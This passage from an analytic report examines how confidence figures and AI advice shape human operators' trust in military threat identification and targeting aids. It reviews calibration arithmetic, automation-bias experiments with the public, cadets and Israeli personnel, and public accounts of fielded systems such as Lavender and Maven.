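A single percentage also doesn't show which part of a threat assessment it covers. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, describe threat evaluation as judging a target's intent, capability and opportunity. If a radar identifies an aircraft's type with 95% confidence, that figure is relevant to the aircraft's capability but not to its pilot's intent. An operator who sees "95%" beside a threat score may apply that certainty to the whole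 assessment. Helldin and colleagues consider showing the system's reasons together with its uncertainty, which would at least let an operator see which part the figure describes. The Navy's TADMUS prototype did something similar in words, by listing the assumptions behind an assessment.

### When the figure is wrong

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the results over many cases, so that about 80% of the labels marked "80%" turn out to be right. A calibrated figure can still be of little use to an operator. An aid that is right 75% of the time and marks every label "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but the operator learns only the aid's overall accuracy from it, which the manual could state.

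Calibration also depends on the traffic, as the illustration for Iraq showed for false missile labels. Engineers might calibrate an aid on a test range where half the tracks are hostile, and find that a certain radar pattern means "hostile" nine times out of ten. In odds, that is 9 to 1. If the battery then deploys where there are ten friendly tracks for every hostile one, the same pattern gives

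9 × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.9 to 1, or about 47%

The screen would still show 90%, almost twice the correct figure, even though the software had not changed and the radar was working properly. Crews could enter the expected mix of traffic before a mission, much as Patriot crews chose among sets of identification points. But a wrong guess would make every figure on the screen wrong, and none of them would look odd.

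People might learn from experience to correct a bad figure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw moving dots for one second, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, with a confidence figure. They said whether they thought the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure was useful. The AI was right half the time, and someone who had worked out what its figures meant could have judged 97% of its answers correctly.

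Li and Steyvers gave four groups different versions of the AI's confidence figure. In the standard version, the AI was probably right when the figure was above 50%. In the overconfident version, it was probably right only above about 75%, and in the underconfident version, above about 25%. In the reversed version, the AI was probably right when the figure was low.

| Version of the figure | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
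|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten rounds, participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% with the standard figure. By the last ten rounds, the rates had fallen to 19% and 18%. With the reversed figure, participants were right 42% of the time, less than the 50% they would have achieved by ignoring it and tossing a coin, so a cue can be worse than none. At the end of the experiment, 44% of that group had still not learned to use the figure, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

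To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers modelled how people turn the displayed figure into a belief about whether the AI is right:

log-odds of belief = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the displayed figure

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the displayed figure affects them. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the figure at face value. At the start, the estimated averages were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, although *w* varied enormously from person to person. On those averages, people read a displayed 50% as about 65%, a displayed 10% as about 29%, and a displayed 90% as about 89%. So before they had any experience of the AI, they trusted its doubtful answers too much. Errors at low figures are the worst kind, because a low figure is supposed to make an operator stop and check.

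People corrected these beliefs because they learned the truth after every round and the AI was wrong half the time. Missile crews have neither the regular feedback nor the frequent errors to learn from, and the screen can even confirm a mistake, as it did when the F/A-18 was lost. Simulators could supply the missing feedback, but only if they reproduce the real system's errors. Learning can also make crews trust the aid too little after a software update, because a crew that had learned to discount a confidence figure that was too high would keep discounting it after engineers corrected it.

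### A figure that people don't follow

Even a sound reliability figure may have little effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own. The experimenters told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. After seeing its answers, the participants reached 49.8%. They could have come close to 76% by copying the AI, if it did as well on these questions as its record suggested. Explanations of the AI's answers changed participants' confidence in their decisions but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

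Unlike the Patriot crews, who relied on the aid too much, these people relied on it too little. When that is the usual mistake, an exaggerated figure can improve results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been, presumably because this pushed them to accept advice that was better than their own judgement. Exaggeration would be unsafe on a weapon console, because it also makes operators more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and operators who discovered it would have reason to doubt every figure on the screen.

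The same review describes a study in which the confidence shown with each prediction had very little effect on trust. People's trust depended more on the accuracy the developers claimed for the model and the accuracy they saw for themselves. In air defence, the equivalents would be what instructors taught and what crews saw on previous shifts. Crews who had learned in training that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles might have given little weight to a symbol suggesting that it had done so.

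People take longer to decide when a cue makes them stop and think. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, reports that low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and made diagnoses take longer. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study also took longer over somewhat confident advice than over highly confident advice, about 12.0 seconds versus 10.3 for correct decisions. But students who saw the cue were no slower on average than those who didn't, because they were faster on the highly confident recommendations and slower on the somewhat confident ones.

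Dividing a shift that way is sensible, but a crew cannot always move time from one track to another. If the only track on the screen has a doubtful label and the battery has 20 seconds to fire, any time spent checking the label comes out of those 20 seconds. The crew has more time to use a cue that appears with the first classification, while the track is still far away, than one that appears with the proposal to engage.

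## Experiments on AI advice in hostile identification

Designers can also change how much operators rely on advice by describing its source. A console might present an identification as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and show how much testing the adviser has had. Since 2022, researchers have tested such descriptions on people deciding whether an aircraft or a person was hostile, or whether to approve a strike. The first participants were members of the public, who often followed bad advice. Cadets and serving military personnel have since been more reluctant to do so.

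### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

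After a participant answered, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. In a control condition, participants got no advice.

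Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. Because the advice was right at random half the time, it contradicted half of all first answers, however accurate those answers were. Participants therefore followed at most 46% of the recommendations that contradicted them.

How the adviser was described made little difference. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points for both AI and human advisers. Participants followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed an AI still in testing more often than a human still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect more mistakes from an unprepared person than from an unfinished program.

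The description of the AI had more effect on participants who were good at the task. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed their answer in about 20% of rounds with the well-tested AI and 16% with the AI still in testing. Those who got none right changed their answer in more than 25% of rounds with an AI, and the description hardly affected them. The estimated chance of switching also varied with background in AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most.

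Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who can't do a task has little to lose by changing an answer. The switching rate also counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right, so it measures how persuasive the advice was, not whether participants relied on it appropriately.

### Reversing a decision to kill

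*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission designed to make participants uncertain about their targets. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants never learned whether it was right.

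The first experiment had 135 participants from a university. When the robot disagreed with their first identification, they reversed it in 58.3% of cases, and their decision about the missile contradicted it in 61.9%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the figures were 67.3% and 66.7%. When the robot agreed, people in both experiments almost always kept their answer.

Neither experiment had a military sample, but both varied how the advice reached people. In the first, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. The second compared three versions on a screen.

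| How participants received the advice | Participants | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text box beside a machine without a human shape | 138 | 65.1% |
| The same machine, speaking and reacting to their choices | 139 | 68.9% |
| Humanoid robot with speech, gestures and facial expressions | 146 | 67.9% |

The differences were statistically significant but small. The text box is the closest of the three to an operator's console, and people deferred to it almost as often as to the humanoid.

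Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is accurate for a robot that answers at random. Whether participants were being unreasonable depends on what they believed about it. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then

chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement = *q*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *q*)]

Participants in the first experiment gave a correct first answer 72% of the time.

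| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that the adviser is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% (the actual robot) | 28% |
| 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |

Switching to an adviser's answer improves a person's results only if the adviser is more accurate than the person. Participants in the second experiment thought the robot was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They reversed their decisions because of that belief, and they had no feedback that could have corrected it.

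The averages for the first experiment imply that when the robot disagreed, participants reversed about 72% of their wrong first answers and 53% of their right ones, so they still gave their own judgement some weight. Even so, their accuracy in these trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and ignoring the robot would not have lowered it. In the second experiment, accuracy in such trials fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The same calculation implies more reversals of right answers than of wrong ones in that experiment, which conflicts with the paper's regression, so the split is uncertain.

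Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. If operators share this reluctance, a wrong "hostile" label would persuade fewer of them than a wrong "friend" label, though participants in this experiment sometimes reversed both kinds of identification.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants also had nothing to check except their own memory, so their reversals were not automation bias in the strict sense. Their situation was more like that of an air-defence operator whose track data are ambiguous, or who has no time to open them.

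### The aircraft task with West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task as the 9,000 members of the public in the earlier survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets will become army officers, but few would have worked as operators yet.

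| Description of the adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Matched public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, while the public responded alike to both descriptions of the adviser's testing. The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.

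Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to being told about an adviser's testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be sensible in real life, but it could not make the cadets more accurate in the experiment because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A single sentence about testing changed how often they accepted both right and wrong advice. Such a sentence on a console helps only if it is true for the conditions the crew is working in.

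Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice (a commission error) in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages seem to be based on all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, their statistical model estimates error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's.

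The same problem affects the finding about good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even with good reason to. But the number of trials in the calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would include rounds where the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The true rejection rate is therefore unclear. Kahn and colleagues also note that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

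The cadets' training may explain their lower error rate, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The difference in errors remained after a statistical adjustment for this and for knowledge of AI, but the adjustment can't remove every other difference between the groups. For example, the surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time.

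### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

A larger military study found a different kind of reluctance. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross on how people respond to targeting recommendations. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real AI decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

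Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when they got more detailed information. Shereshevsky says that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The journal article *Black Box Warfare* (2026) presents the result as challenging widespread fears about deference to machines.

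A preference for human sources is a fair challenge to the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI proposes, but it doesn't show that people catch an AI's mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers approve 80% of right and 60% of wrong recommendations from human analysts, and 70% of right and 50% of wrong recommendations from an AI. Their approval rate is ten points lower for the AI in both cases, yet half of the AI's wrong recommendations still lead to strikes. A test for commission errors has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many of them officers approve.

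It is also unclear whether the extra detail led participants to approve more good recommendations, more bad ones, or both. In the vehicle-choice experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who could see the aid's reasoning accepted more correct advice but did not reject wrong advice more often.

Deciding to strike also involves more than identifying a target. An officer can agree that a building is a military target but refuse to approve the strike because of the people next door. This may be why the AI fared worst when the collateral damage was high, and it limits how far the study applies to a missile crew looking at one unidentified track. The experiments were surveys with simulated decisions, as planned in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, so participants were under less pressure than officers in a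 war.

These results are compatible with the high reversal rates for the robot. Participants were only about 55% confident in what they had seen when the robot advised them, and those who resisted its advice had been more confident than those who gave in. The Israeli participants, by contrast, had the information in front of them and were working in a familiar field. People may defer to a machine mostly when they doubt their own perception, which would put an operator with an ambiguous track and little time at greater risk of doing so than an officer reviewing a file.

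Distrust also appears in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions. Participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether it understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following its advice blindly. But participants' own accounts of their reasons may not match how they would act.

### Advice before or after the operator's own answer

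In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. This let researchers count how often people changed their answers, but Patriot operators see the label from the start. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, so the experiments could understate how readily people accept a label they see first. The airline pilots who replanned flights around bad weather did worse when they saw the computer's route first.

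Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a system could require operators to deliberate before it gives its recommendation, or give one only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals.

A crew's independent first answer also provides a useful signal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew working alone identifies 80% of tracks correctly, the computer identifies 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated.

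| Outcome | Share of tracks |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72% |
| Both wrong | 2% |
| They disagree | 26% |

When the crew and the computer classify a track separately and agree, they are right about 97% of the time, so the crew can reserve its slow checks for the quarter of tracks on which they differ. If the crew sees the computer's label first and adopts it, the two always agree, so the crew cannot use disagreement to find the 10% of labels that are wrong. Comparing the two judgments helps less if both depend on the same faulty radar data.

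None of these experiments compared a recommendation with the evidence alone, and the best evidence on that question is still the older work on status and command displays. None compared a single answer with arguments for and against it either, and the Navy's test of its TADMUS prototype did not settle that question. The Israeli comparison of brief and detailed information comes closest to these comparisons.

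Larger trials with military crews would be expensive. Experimenters need about 385 independent decisions on wrong labels per format to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a format in which crews accept 50% of wrong labels and one in which they accept 40%. If only one label in ten is wrong, to keep the aid realistic, they need nearly 4,000 decisions per format. Online surveys can easily collect that many, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from the public.

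### What the public can see of fielded systems

Armed forces already use AI to nominate targets, mostly on the ground. Kahn and colleagues mention Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine's Delta, and the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to find targets. With Maven, a US Army corps reportedly needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These accounts describe speed and staffing, but not what a nominated target looks like on the screen.

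In a June 2024 statement reported in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the Israeli military said that Habsora (Gospel) directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, and that analysts must investigate each one independently and get an authorised officer's approval. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A legal scholar quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications, likewise calls Gospel a support tool whose recommendations commanders can disregard. The military later repeated its argument that humans make the decisions in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. These accounts describe approval mode, which offers no protection if the officer doesn't notice a reason to refuse.

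By contrast, one of six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call in 2024 said he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed and had "zero added value as a human". Sources also described an internal check in which about one identification in ten was wrong, but no outside body has audited that figure. Kahn and colleagues doubt reports that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander can set a low threshold and an officer can then quickly check whatever passes it. GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026) reports the journalist Katrina Manson's view that little time passed between the AI's output and the strikes,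 but she draws partly on the +972 investigation.

If commanders did set a threshold, it is part of the display, because it determines which names an officer sees. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. Here, the commander never sees the alternatives that the software has filtered out. The naval officers who chose from a shortened menu of responses were in a similar position.

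The volume of nominations matters as much as their layout. A former Israeli military chief said that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 100 nominations would finish in 33 minutes, while investigating each for an hour would take 100 hours, the work of 12 or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. A better display might shorten the investigation, but it can't make 20 seconds enough. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 20 seconds and the 100 targets a day come from accounts of different systems.

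None of these accounts shows whether the officer sees a bare name, a score, a ranked list or the reasons for the nomination, and this could greatly affect the officer's decision. Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could link a person to an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address, though it could not establish exactly what Lavender uses. Seeing that a man was listed because he had changed his phone three times could lead an officer to ask whether the war had displaced him, a question that a score of 87 would not prompt.

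TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an officer on an experiment planned to follow a two-week trial in July 2025. Machines would generate courses of action and help show the risks, gains and losses of each. This would put drawbacks next to a recommendation, something like the evidence for and against in the Navy's prototype. In that account, the Air Force does not say how the screen would present the drawbacks or whether the experiment would include wrong recommendations.

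Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Runway, an Australian air force website, summarises a related warning from experts that the Pentagon lacks the staff, test facilities and evaluation processes to verify such systems independently. If they are right, the Pentagon would struggle to justify showing operators the words "extensively tested", which nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to change their answers.
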